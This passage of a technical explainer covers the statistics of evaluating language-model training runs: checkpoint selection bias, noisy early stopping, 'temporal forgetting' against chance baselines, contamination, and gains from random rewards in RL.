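print(np.mean(seen), np.mean(unseen))
```

The second number estimates how much choosing the best checkpoint improves the score on new questions. The 200 splits reuse the same answers, so their spread is not a standard error. Questions that share a source should stay in the same half.

In their main comparison, Chang and colleagues used separate sets of questions to choose checkpoints and to test them. They analysed 60 runs on maths, with 305 to 313 validation questions and either 1,319 or 500 test questions. They also varied the number of validation questions to see how much a larger validation set helps. Later they repeated the experiment with 12 new runs on commonsense questions, using 1,024 questions for choosing and 4,000 for testing, and fixed the whole procedure before training. The table gives the results of choosing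 the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, in percentage points on the test questions, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Comparison | Maths | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation set instead of 32 questions | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) |
| Instead of choosing the lowest validation loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) |
| Instead of keeping the last checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

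More validation questions led to better choices, and accuracy was a better guide than loss, but neither result shows that choosing a checkpoint was better than using the last one. On maths, the checkpoint chosen with 32 questions was 0.31 points worse than the last one on average, although the interval for that difference just includes zero. Choosing with the full validation set only matched the last checkpoint.

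The last row is consistent with choosing helping slightly, hurting slightly or making no difference, but it makes an average gain of half a point unlikely for runs like these. Results varied by set-up, and choosing by accuracy did better than keeping the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 maths set-ups and worse in 10. A further test used 1,024 maths questions to choose among checkpoints from 12 of the existing runs. The estimated gain over the last checkpoint was larger, at 0.35 points, but with only four set-ups its interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34.

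Chang and colleagues also tried a way of choosing a checkpoint without knowing the correct answers. For each question, they found the answer that the run's checkpoints gave most often, then chose the checkpoint that agreed with these answers most. This did about as well as choosing by accuracy, and its advantage over the last checkpoint was equally uncertain, at 0.15 points on maths and 0.12 on commonsense.

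The last checkpoint may have been hard to beat because the learning rate fell steadily throughout each run, which lets the weights settle. But keeping the last checkpoint would be a mistake in an RL run that collapses. The run with mismatched arithmetic, for example, ended with less than a quarter of its best validation reward.

### Why the lowest loss can pick the wrong checkpoint

The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was less accurate than the last checkpoint, by 0.70 points on maths (interval 0.09 to 1.37) and by 0.96 points on commonsense questions. A developer who kept only the checkpoint with the lowest loss would, on average, have discarded a more accurate one.

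Chang and colleagues show that loss and accuracy diverge but don't investigate why. One possible reason is that loss depends on how confident the model is, while accuracy depends only on which answer it gives. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. An early checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on the other 30. If it always picks the more probable answer, its accuracy is 70 per cent, and its loss is

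$$-(0.70\log 0.6 + 0.30\log 0.4) = 0.63$$

A later checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on 75 questions and 0.05 on the other 25. Its accuracy has risen to 75 per cent, but its loss has risen too:

$$-(0.75\log 0.95 + 0.25\log 0.05) = 0.79$$

The later model makes fewer mistakes, but it gives its wrong answers much higher probabilities, which the loss penalises heavily. The higher loss is a disadvantage if the developer needs reliable probabilities, but choosing by loss picks the wrong checkpoint if only the answers matter.

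The wording of longer answers may also contribute. The loss covers every token of the example solution, so it can rise when the model solves the problem correctly in its own words.

### Choosing repeatedly on a small test

A selection bias of about a point is small compared with the bias that arises when a system chooses repeatedly based on a few questions. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model writes four new versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version. The model's weights never change, so the loop chooses among instructions instead of checkpoints, but the statistical problem is the same.

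The researchers registered their predictions in advance and tested every loop's final instructions on 600 separate questions. When the loops used 16 questions to choose instructions, their final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on the separate ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The excess is larger than in the SFT experiments mainly because scores from 16 questions are noisy. With 16 questions and 50 per cent accuracy, the standard error of one score is 12.5 points, compared with 3.1 for 256 questions. A loop also considers 80 candidates, while most of the SFT runs had 10 or 11 checkpoints. Each round starts from the winner of the last, so a bad choice can affect every later round, whereas choosing a checkpoint after training has ended can't damage the training.

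The real gain was sometimes large even though the reported gain was too high. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by type, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved by 13.7 points on the separate questions when its loop used 16 questions to choose, and by 24.2 points when it used 256. Loops that began with good instructions had less room to improve. In four such loops with 16 questions, the reported gain on TREC averaged 12.5 points, but accuracy on the separate questions fell by 2.2 points.

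Requiring stronger evidence for each change didn't solve the problem. When Hu and Tang accepted a rewrite only if its advantage was statistically significant, the final gains on TREC were 7.4 points lower for the 1.5-billion-weight model and 12.3 points lower for a larger one. When there are few questions, a strict test rejects many real improvements along with the false ones.

Leaving the choices alone and measuring the result separately worked better. The researchers scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large to confirm a small gain, and confirming one would take several hundred questions.

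### Choosing from the training log in RL

*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose a checkpoint without a validation set. The method uses data that RL software already logs, namely the reward for each answer and the probability the model gave each token. For each checkpoint, it selects the training questions from the previous 100 steps on which the model was least certain, usually 3 to 10 per cent of the total, judged by the average log-probability of the model's answers. It then chooses the checkpoint with the highest average reward on these hard questions.

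The study trained three models with a billion weights or fewer on each of three sets of maths problems, saved ten checkpoints per run, and repeated each run with three seeds. It then tested the chosen checkpoints on four benchmarks, which gave 36 comparisons with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint did better in 24, worse in 10 and tied in two, with an average lead of 1.2 points.

The RL result is more encouraging than the SFT result, but most of the advantage comes from two benchmarks. The average lead was 2.8 points on AMC 2023, which has only about 50 problems, and 1.5 points on MATH-500. The researchers had used MATH-500 to decide what share of the questions to keep, so selection partly explains their result on it. On the other two benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, the average leads were 0.4 and 0.0 points. RL runs fluctuate more than SFT runs, so choosing a checkpoint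 may well help more in RL, but these experiments are too small and noisy to establish that.

### Stopping after several declines

Early stopping means ending a run before its planned length because the scores have stopped improving. Under a common rule, the developer stops training after $k$ consecutive scores, each lower than the one before, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score.

The rule makes sense if quality truly falls after a peak, as it can when a model exploits its reward. But noise can trigger the rule, because it acts on the first unfavourable result. Suppose a model improves by 0.5 points at every checkpoint, the errors in its scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and $k$ is 2.

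| Checkpoint | True accuracy | Error | Score | Consecutive declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | +0.2 | 50.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 50.5 | +1.9 | 52.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 51.0 | +0.6 | 51.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 51.5 | −0.3 | 51.2 | 2 |

Training stops at the fourth checkpoint, although the model has improved at every step and would have reached 55 per cent by the eleventh. The developer also keeps the second checkpoint, which is worse than the two that followed it. With independent, normally distributed errors, any three consecutive scores from this run have about a 9 per cent chance of showing two declines. Eleven checkpoints contain nine such groups, so the chance of a false stop somewhere in the run is a little over half.

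If a run has levelled off and its scores differ only by chance, any three consecutive scores are equally likely to come in each of six orders, one of which is two declines in a row. Over ten checkpoints, the chance of seeing two declines in a row at least once is 77 per cent. Requiring three declines in a row ($k=3$) lowers this to 23 per cent, but a real decline then takes longer to detect.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer false stops. Its system applies this rule to many training jobs on shared graphics processors, so that stopping declining jobs frees processors for others. With $k=2$, it stopped 99.3 per cent of the RL jobs whose quality was going to fall and 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. A rule based on when the training loss levelled off stopped 38 per cent of the declining jobs and 25 per cent of the healthy ones.

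All of these results come from a simulation. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial score curves, some of which rose throughout while others peaked and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. Falls of that size are easy to tell from noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, and at that level the rule wrongly stopped 2.9 per cent of healthy jobs. When they raised the noise to 0.12, it wrongly stopped 14 per cent of healthy jobs and missed 30 per cent of declining ones. They also assumed that errors at different checkpoints were independent, and they warn that correlated errors would probably cause more false stops. They say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training runs.

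The best value of $k$ also depends on how often the developer tests the model. The simulated RL jobs were tested after every 15 per cent of training, so a job that peaked 65 per cent of the way through had only two or three tests left. With $k=4$, the system stopped only 2 of the 200 jobs, compared with 93 at $k=2$. A developer with fifty checkpoints would have enough tests to use a larger $k$, and would need one because there would be many more chances for a false alarm.

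A developer can often avoid stopping a run too early by looking at the size of the fall as well as the number of declines. In the worked example, the score fell 1.2 points from its peak, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.1 for the difference between two such scores. Before ending the run, the developer can test the current checkpoint and the apparent best one on new questions, using the paired standard error to compare them. The developer can also save the latest checkpoint along with the best one, and resume training from the latest if the decline turns out to be noise.

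## Questions answered correctly and later missed

An average score shows how many questions a model gets right, but not which ones. In the invented run below, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Question | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
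| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total right | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The total doubles, but the last checkpoint misses B and C, which the model had answered correctly before. Comparing the first and last checkpoints question by question would show the loss of B but not of C, because both get C wrong.

Whether such losses matter depends on the questions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* argues that facts aren't interchangeable, since knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. If the questions are all similar arithmetic problems, the average score may be all a developer needs.

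### Temporal forgetting

In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this pattern temporal forgetting. They trained three open Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion weights and two with 7 billion, on 4,000 maths problems. They trained each model with GRPO and, separately, with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model. They saved eight checkpoints from each run and had each checkpoint answer every test question once, using greedy decoding (a temperature of 0).

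The temporal forgetting score is the percentage of questions that at least one checkpoint got right and the last one got wrong. In the invented run, it is two questions out of six, or 33 per cent. On three main tests, the scores ranged from 6.4 per cent (Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on MATH-500) to 56.1 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each). The 2025 abstract describes this range as a share of the final model's errors, but the results give it as a share of all questions. As a share of errors, the range is 17 to 75 per cent.

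The most striking example comes from a reinforcement learning run with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. The model solved 76.7 per cent of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, at one checkpoint or another, but only 30 per cent at the last checkpoint. On a set of 30 problems, that is a fall from 23 to 9. The 2026 version by Li, Xu and colleagues, published under the same title at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference, replaces this example with a run of Qwen2.5-7B.

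### An unchanging model that seems to forget

Suppose that training has no effect at all, and the model always has a 0.3 probability of solving a certain problem. It tries the problem once at each of eight checkpoints. It misses at the last one with probability 0.7, and it succeeds at least once in the seven before with probability $1-0.7^7$. The probability of both is

$$0.7\times(1-0.7^7) = 0.64$$

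So 64 per cent of such problems would count as forgotten, even though the model hasn't changed. With only two checkpoints, the figure would be $0.3\times0.7$, or 21 per cent. Saving more checkpoints raises the score because each one gives the model another chance to answer correctly by luck.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which lowers the expected figure, because a model rarely misses very easy questions and rarely solves very hard ones. If the probabilities follow the beta distribution that Wang found on many tests, and average accuracy is $a$, the share of questions missed at all eight checkpoints is

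$$\prod_{i=1}^{8}\left(1-\frac{a}{i}\right)$$

Subtracting this from $1-a$, the share missed at the last checkpoint, gives the apparent forgetting. The table compares the reported scores with both calculations. All figures are percentages, and the AIME row assumes eight checkpoints.

| Run and test | Final accuracy | Reported forgetting | Unchanging model, equally hard questions | Unchanging model, mixed difficulty |
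|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT, GPQA-Diamond | 25.3 | 56.1 | 65 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, RL, AIME | 30.0 | 46.7 | 64 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, GPQA-Diamond | 33.8 | 40.9 | 63 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO, OlympiadBench | 39.7 | 19.0 | 59 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO, MATH-500 | 79.8 | 6.4 | 20 | 16 |

None of the 18 scores on the three main tests exceeds what an unchanging model could score if all the questions were equally hard. Several are even lower than the figure for questions of mixed difficulty, probably because neighbouring checkpoints tend to give the same greedy answer and early checkpoints were often less accurate than the last. The highest score, 56.1 per cent, comes from a model whose final accuracy was about the same as random guessing among four options. Pure guessing would have scored 65 per cent, which is almost the maximum for an unchanging model with eight checkpoints.

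These calculations don't show that the models forgot nothing. They show that the forgetting score can't tell a lost ability from an unreliable one.

### What the study did about chance

Li and colleagues chose greedy decoding to reduce random variation, but they didn't compare their scores with a chance model. With greedy decoding, the answer can still change between checkpoints, because a tiny change in the weights can switch which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and that can change the rest of the solution. A problem the model solves in half of its sampled attempts may therefore flip between right and wrong during training while its success probability stays at one half.

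The results show signs of such flipping. In the GRPO run of Qwen2.5-7B, 32.3 per cent of OlympiadBench questions went from right to wrong between two neighbouring checkpoints at least once. At the last checkpoint, the model missed some of these (19.0 per cent of all questions) and answered the rest correctly (13.3 per cent).

To show that multiple choice wasn't responsible, the 2026 version adds TheoremQA, a set of 800 science questions without answer options. Two models trained with GRPO had forgetting scores of 21.9 and 20.4 per cent on it. Guessing among options therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a model can also be inconsistent when it writes its own answer. For the first of these models, the mixed-difficulty calculation gives 31 per cent.

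The researchers also compared 13 published reasoning models with the models their developers had started from. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, for example, raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 42.5 to 56.6 per cent by solving 23.3 per cent of the questions for the first time and losing 9.2 per cent. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* provides a way to estimate how much of such a loss comes from guessing. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, so there is one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong ones. If accuracy is $a$ before training and $b$ after it, the expected loss by chance is

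$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}\times(1-b)$$

One of the 13 models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, went from 35.4 to 36.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond and lost 15.7 per cent of the questions. The formula gives an expected loss of $0.646/3\times0.631$, or 13.6 per cent. Averaged over all 13 models, the loss was 14.8 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent from the formula. The formula may overstate the effect of chance, since a model can be confidently wrong instead of guessing, but it suggests that chance can account for most of the loss on GPQA-Diamond.

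For two of these models, the researchers gave each question eight attempts and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Some questions still went from solved to unsolved, but chance alone can cause this. If a model has a 0.1 probability of solving a question both before and after training, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 57 per cent of the time. The model would then solve the question before training and miss it afterwards in 25 per cent of cases ($0.57\times0.43$).

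The 2026 version proposes that RL strengthens reasoning while weakening comprehension and factual recall, but its error analysis provides little support for this explanation. Comprehension and recall errors rose from 42.6 to 45.4 per cent of all errors in Qwen2.5-7B, but the total number of errors fell. On MATH-500, the error rate fell from 46.8 to 26.2 per cent, so if the same percentages applied there, comprehension and recall errors would have fallen from about 20 to 12 per cent of questions. The analysis also covered wrong answers in general instead of the forgotten questions.

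*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) did include a control for chance. The researchers counted how often an image classifier misclassified a training image it had previously classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 31 per cent of the images had no such losses in any of five runs. For the control, the researchers updated the network randomly, using shuffled gradients from ordinary training. These updates caused at most two losses per image and usually none, so random movement of the weights didn't explain the images with frequent losses.

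Toneva and colleagues also found that runs with different seeds forgot largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.89 between runs in how often each image was forgotten. This is weaker evidence of real forgetting, because images on the border between two classes would often flip between right and wrong in every run.

### Drawing answers from several checkpoints

Li and colleagues used the differences between checkpoints to get better answers, a method they call temporal sampling. Instead of drawing all the answers from the last checkpoint, it takes the first from the last checkpoint, the second from the one before, and so on in rotation. With 64 answers and eight checkpoints, each checkpoint writes eight. If checkpoint $j$ solves a problem with probability $p_j$, the probability of at least one correct answer is

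$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{8}(1-p_j)^8$$

If $p_j$ is the same at every checkpoint, this equals $1-(1-p)^{64}$, which is the probability when all 64 answers come from the last checkpoint. An unchanging model would therefore gain nothing from temporal sampling for the same number of answers, except by chance. This makes temporal sampling a better test for real change than the forgetting score.

The researchers tried it on Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO, at a temperature of 0.6. These are the approximate advantages, in percentage points, over 64 answers from the last checkpoint.

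| How the 64 answers are used | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is correct | 19 | 13 | 4 |
| The most common answer is correct | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| A reward model picks a correct answer | 7 | 8 | 1 |

These gains are evidence that on some problems the last checkpoint was less likely to succeed than earlier ones. The tests are small, though. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 19 points is about six of them.

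The first row also magnifies small changes. If a model's success probability falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 falls from 86 to 17 per cent, though someone who asks the question once would hardly notice. Finding one correct answer among 64 is useful only if something can recognise it, such as a program that checks a proof. The gains in the other two rows don't depend on such a check, and they are mostly smaller.

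Temporal sampling may work partly because earlier checkpoints produce a wider range of approaches. Merging the last four checkpoints did worse than sampling from them. With 64 answers, temporal sampling raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by 10.7 points on AIME 2024, 9.5 on AMC 2023 and 7.6 on AIME 2025.

### Measuring the success probability

To find out whether a model has become worse at a question, a developer has to ask the question many times at each checkpoint, using the same settings and a temperature above zero. Li and colleagues plot success rates for ten AIME 2024 problems at six checkpoints. Every rate is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that they sampled 32 answers per problem at each checkpoint.

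On one problem the model got 0, 7 and 0 answers right at three successive checkpoints, which is hard to explain by chance. On another, its success rate varied between 47 and 78 per cent, which chance could produce. Across all ten problems, the variation is about 1.6 times what would be expected if each problem's success probability never changed (chi-squared test, p ≈ 0.006). Chance could therefore account for nearly two thirds of the variation, and the rest probably reflects real changes in the model. If the researchers picked these ten problems because their success rates moved, this estimate overstates the real changes on a typical problem.

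Smaller changes take more answers to detect. If a model's chance of answering a question correctly falls from 0.6 to 0.3, about 40 answers from each checkpoint give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. A fall from 0.3 to 0.2 takes about 290 answers from each. Testing 500 questions separately at the 5 per cent level would also produce about 25 false alarms if nothing had changed.

A developer can avoid these false alarms by collecting two batches of answers, using the first to identify the questions on which the later checkpoint did worse and the second to measure the fall on those questions. Suppose accuracy on 60 such questions falls from 70 to 40 per cent in the first batch, but from 58 to 52 per cent in the second. The fair estimate is a fall of 6 points, and most of the 30-point fall in the first batch came from selection bias.

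Estimating the typical change over a whole test takes far fewer answers, because the developer doesn't need to know which questions changed. Two answers per question at each checkpoint are enough. Let $D_{AA}$ be the share of questions on which two answers from checkpoint $A$ differ in correctness, $D_{BB}$ the same for checkpoint $B$, and $D_{AB}$ the share when one answer comes from each. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the success probabilities on question $i$ at the two checkpoints, then on average

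$$D_{AB}-\frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$$

If the answers differ on 30 per cent of questions within $A$, 28 per cent within $B$ and 33 per cent between them, the left side is 0.04. Its square root is 0.2, so the success probability typically changed by about 20 percentage points. This estimate includes gains as well as losses, and it is rough with only a few hundred questions.

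Even a real fall in the success rate at the last checkpoint may be ordinary fluctuation during the run, so the developer should test the model on the same questions at several checkpoints near the end. If the model solved a problem about 60 per cent of the time in the middle of the run and about 30 per cent of the time at each of the last four checkpoints, it has probably lost some of its ability to solve it. If the rates at those four checkpoints were 60, 30, 65 and 30 per cent, the final drop may be only fluctuation, since stopping one checkpoint earlier would have shown no loss.

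## Overfitting and gains confined to one benchmark

A model can gain ten points on a benchmark and keep them at every later checkpoint without improving on questions outside that benchmark. Retesting the checkpoints on the same questions won't reveal this. The cause may be overfitting, contamination, or real but narrow learning.

An overfitted model improves only on questions it was trained on. Testing it on questions kept out of training usually reveals the overfitting, unless the developer has used results on those questions so often to make choices about the run that the choices are fitted to them too.

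A test is contaminated if earlier training text contained its questions, often with their answers. Contamination raises scores both before and after further training, so it doesn't produce a gain by itself. A gain appears if further training makes the model use what it remembers more often. Suppose a model has seen 300 of the 500 questions in a test. Before RL, it recalls the answers to 150 of them and solves 80 of the other 200, so it scores 46 per cent. After RL, it recalls 255 answers and still solves 80 of the other 200, so it scores 67 per cent. The 21-point gain may last for the rest of the run, but the model's score on unseen questions is 40 per cent both before and after RL.

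A model that has learned narrowly improves on new questions of the kind it practised, but not on other tasks. The hypothetical model that improved on only one publisher's word problems is an example.

### A maths run that got worse at other tasks

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tracked a narrow gain over a training run. They used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 maths problems, after removing any that overlapped with their tests. They trained on the full set twice and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps. They used four maths benchmarks as in-domain tests and twelve others, on programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking, as out-of-domain tests.

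The table gives changes from the starting model in percentage points. It also gives odds ratios, which are the odds of a correct answer (the number right divided by the number wrong) after training divided by the odds before training. A ratio of 1.30 means the odds rose by 30 per cent. An asterisk marks $p<0.05$.

| Step | In-domain change | Odds ratio | Out-of-domain change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
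| 100 | +1.74 | 1.10 | −0.31 | 0.99 |
| 200 | +2.07 | 1.12 | −0.47 | 0.98* |
| 300 | +3.19 | 1.19* | −0.63 | 0.97* |
| 600 | +4.53 | 1.28* | −0.92 | 0.96* |
| 900 | +4.91 | 1.31* | −1.11 | 0.95* |
| 1,200 | +4.72 | 1.30* | −1.47 | 0.94* |

From step 600, after one pass through the problems, the in-domain gain stayed between 3.9 and 5.3 points, while the out-of-domain loss kept growing, from 0.9 to 1.5 points. A developer who watched only the maths scores would have missed the decline elsewhere.

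Hu and colleagues don't give intervals for these changes, but their figures allow rough estimates. If every answer is independent, the accuracies on the maths tests imply a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the final in-domain gain has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2.6 to 6.9 points. Out of domain, a drop of 0.31 points was not significant and a drop of 0.47 was, which suggests a standard error of about 0.2 points and a 95 per cent interval of about 1.1 to 1.9 points for the final drop. These intervals leave out seed variance, and the trajectory comes from a single run.

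The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. By the end, accuracy had risen by 9.1 points on GSM8K, which supplies nearly half of the in-domain answers, but had fallen by 11.4 points on MATH-500, from 84.2 to 72.8 per cent. The MATH-500 score had already dropped to 73.0 after half a pass through the problems and then hardly moved. Another model that the team trained for one pass on maths scored 87.1. The fall may therefore reflect a difference in how the team ran the test rather than a lost ability. Such a difference would distort comparisons with the starting model, but not the trend between checkpoints, as long as the team tested all the checkpoints in the same way.

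The out-of-domain results were also mixed. Accuracy fell from 52.0 to 46.9 per cent on a finance test but rose by 2 to 3 points on two medical tests.

Hu and colleagues attribute the widening gap to overfitting. Narrow learning is a better description, because the maths tests contained no training questions. It doesn't always harm other tasks. A Llama model with 3 billion weights gained 6.5 points in-domain and 1.4 points out of domain after the team trained it on maths. The team also compared 18 published models with the models their developers had started from. In 13 cases, the in-domain change was better than the out-of-domain change. The average difference was 6.1 points, but the median was about 2.5, because a few models changed by very large amounts.

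### Gains from random rewards

Hu and colleagues rewarded correct answers, which would be expected to improve a model's maths. Gains from random rewards are harder to explain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Accuracy also rose by 24.1 points when the answer key was wrong, and by 13.8 points when they rewarded only the format.

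*Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that the effect transferred poorly to Llama and OLMo2 models, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the Qwen2.5 models. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and they are much harder than those in MATH-500, so a small gain there doesn't prove that the gain on MATH-500 came from memorization.

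Some of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several RL papers, starting with *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. If a model's starting score is low because its answers aren't where the grader checks for them, training can raise the score by changing only the format. Chandak et al. argue that RL should at least beat a prompt containing a few worked examples, which requires no training.

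#### Existing habits and clipping

*Spurious Rewards* proposes that random rewards strengthen behaviors the model already has, through clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. The limit is commonly 1.2 times the previous value, so a probability of 0.05 can rise by only 0.01, while one of 0.80 can rise by 0.16. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, but the limit restricts increases more for rare tokens than for common ones, so the model's usual way of answering becomes more common. If that way works well, accuracy rises. This would explain why the effect varies between model families, since their usual ways of answering differ.

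In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by switching clipping off. Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. When clipping was on, it affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't require clipping. The model's existing habits could still matter, because something other than clipping may strengthen them.

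#### Contamination

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave models the first 80 per cent of each question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct final answer on 58.0 per cent of MATH-500 questions but on none from AIME 2025. A Llama model reached it on 2.8 per cent of MATH-500 questions and also on none from AIME 2025. The 58 per cent is hard to explain unless the Qwen model had seen many of the questions before, though some easy questions are predictable from their opening. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

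Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated new arithmetic problems so that the model could not recall the answers. Correct rewards gave steady improvements on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. Together, the two experiments make contamination a likely cause of much of the Qwen gain on MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues disagree, because a smaller Qwen maths model that may also be contaminated gained less, while a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning improved. In a run without clipping, the Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. But they also write that the models the Llama model was derived from show contamination on MATH-500, so its improvement doesn't rule out contamination.

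#### Model strength

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that stronger models suffer less from random rewards, because fewer of their answers are wrong and could earn a reward by luck. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers to a question are correct. They define damage as the part of the push towards correct answers that is lost when random rewards replace correct ones. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

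With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. As a strong model improves further, wrongly rewarded answers provably account for a smaller share of the damage.

The formula also gives 1.75 for 2 correct answers, so low damage isn't unique to strong models. The expected damage also equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards don't push any model towards correct answers. The formula can help explain why the curves of strong models fluctuate less, but not why their accuracy rises.

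#### The same rewards, different results

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difference comes from the answers or from the model that learns from them. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, from just before and just after its developers switched to more selective training text. Both checkpoints learned from identical stored answers with identical random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Answer quality can't explain this difference, because both learned from the same answers. Recalled test answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the test used newly generated word problems.

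In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The training prompts contained no problems to solve, so training probably raised the score by strengthening a way of answering that the model already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be superficial. For example, the model could simply be producing correct answers more reliably.

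These gains were also erratic. In ordinary training with random rewards, the later checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average from a start of 13.5 per cent. Four of its eight runs finished between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent, so the other four must have averaged close to the starting score. Across 12 checkpoints from this stage of OLMo-2's training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards give no steady improvement, which is compatible with occasional large jumps like these.

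Contamination therefore can't explain every gain from random rewards, even if it explains much of the best-known one. The idea that random rewards strengthen habits the model already had fits more of the results, but nobody has established how this happens, and Gupta and Joshi treat the question as open.

### A comparison with three controls

To test whether a gain extends beyond one benchmark, a developer can train two models from different families, each once with correct rewards and once with random ones. All four set-ups should use the same training questions and number of steps, and the developer should repeat each with several seeds. The developer then tests the starting and trained models on the original benchmark, a set of fresh questions and a different task. The starting models should get the same number of attempts per question as the trained ones, and a prompt that makes the required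 answer format clear.

| Control | What it rules out if the gain holds up | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions of the same kind | Recalled test answers and overfitting to the training questions | Learning that helps only with this kind of question |
| A second model family | A peculiarity of one family's earlier training | A weakness that both families share |
| Random rewards, which should produce a smaller gain | An effect that needs no information about correct answers | A flaw in the grader that the model has learned to exploit |

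The fresh questions should be as hard as the old ones, or a smaller gain could reflect their difficulty. A model that has seen neither set should score about the same on both. The difference between the two gains should also be large relative to its standard error. If each set has 500 questions and each gain has a standard error of 2.2 points, the difference has a standard error of 3.1 points. A gain of 20 points on the old questions and 3 on the new ones is then clear evidence of a benchmark-specific effect, but gains of 6 and 3 are not.

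Subtracting the random-reward gain from the correct-reward gain estimates how much of the gain came from information about correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this is $29.1-21.4$, or 7.7 points. The other 21.4 points may also be a real improvement, since a more reliable way of answering can help on new questions too, and results on the fresh questions show whether it does.

Tu and colleagues recommend at least three seeds, which may be too few for the random-reward control. If half of all runs jump, as they did for one OLMo-2 checkpoint, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of the three will, and the developer will then wrongly credit the whole gain to the correct rewards.

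Suppose the first model gains 20 points on the old benchmark with correct rewards and 14 with random ones. On fresh questions, it gains 6 points with correct rewards and none with random ones. The model learned something from the correct rewards that carries over to new questions, but a claim of 20 points would be more than three times the gain on fresh questions. If the second family also gains about 6 points on the fresh questions, the method probably works beyond the first family. If the second family gains nothing, it may have been too weak to produce enough correct answers for the rewards to reinforce. The developer can check this in the training log before concluding that the method works for only one family.

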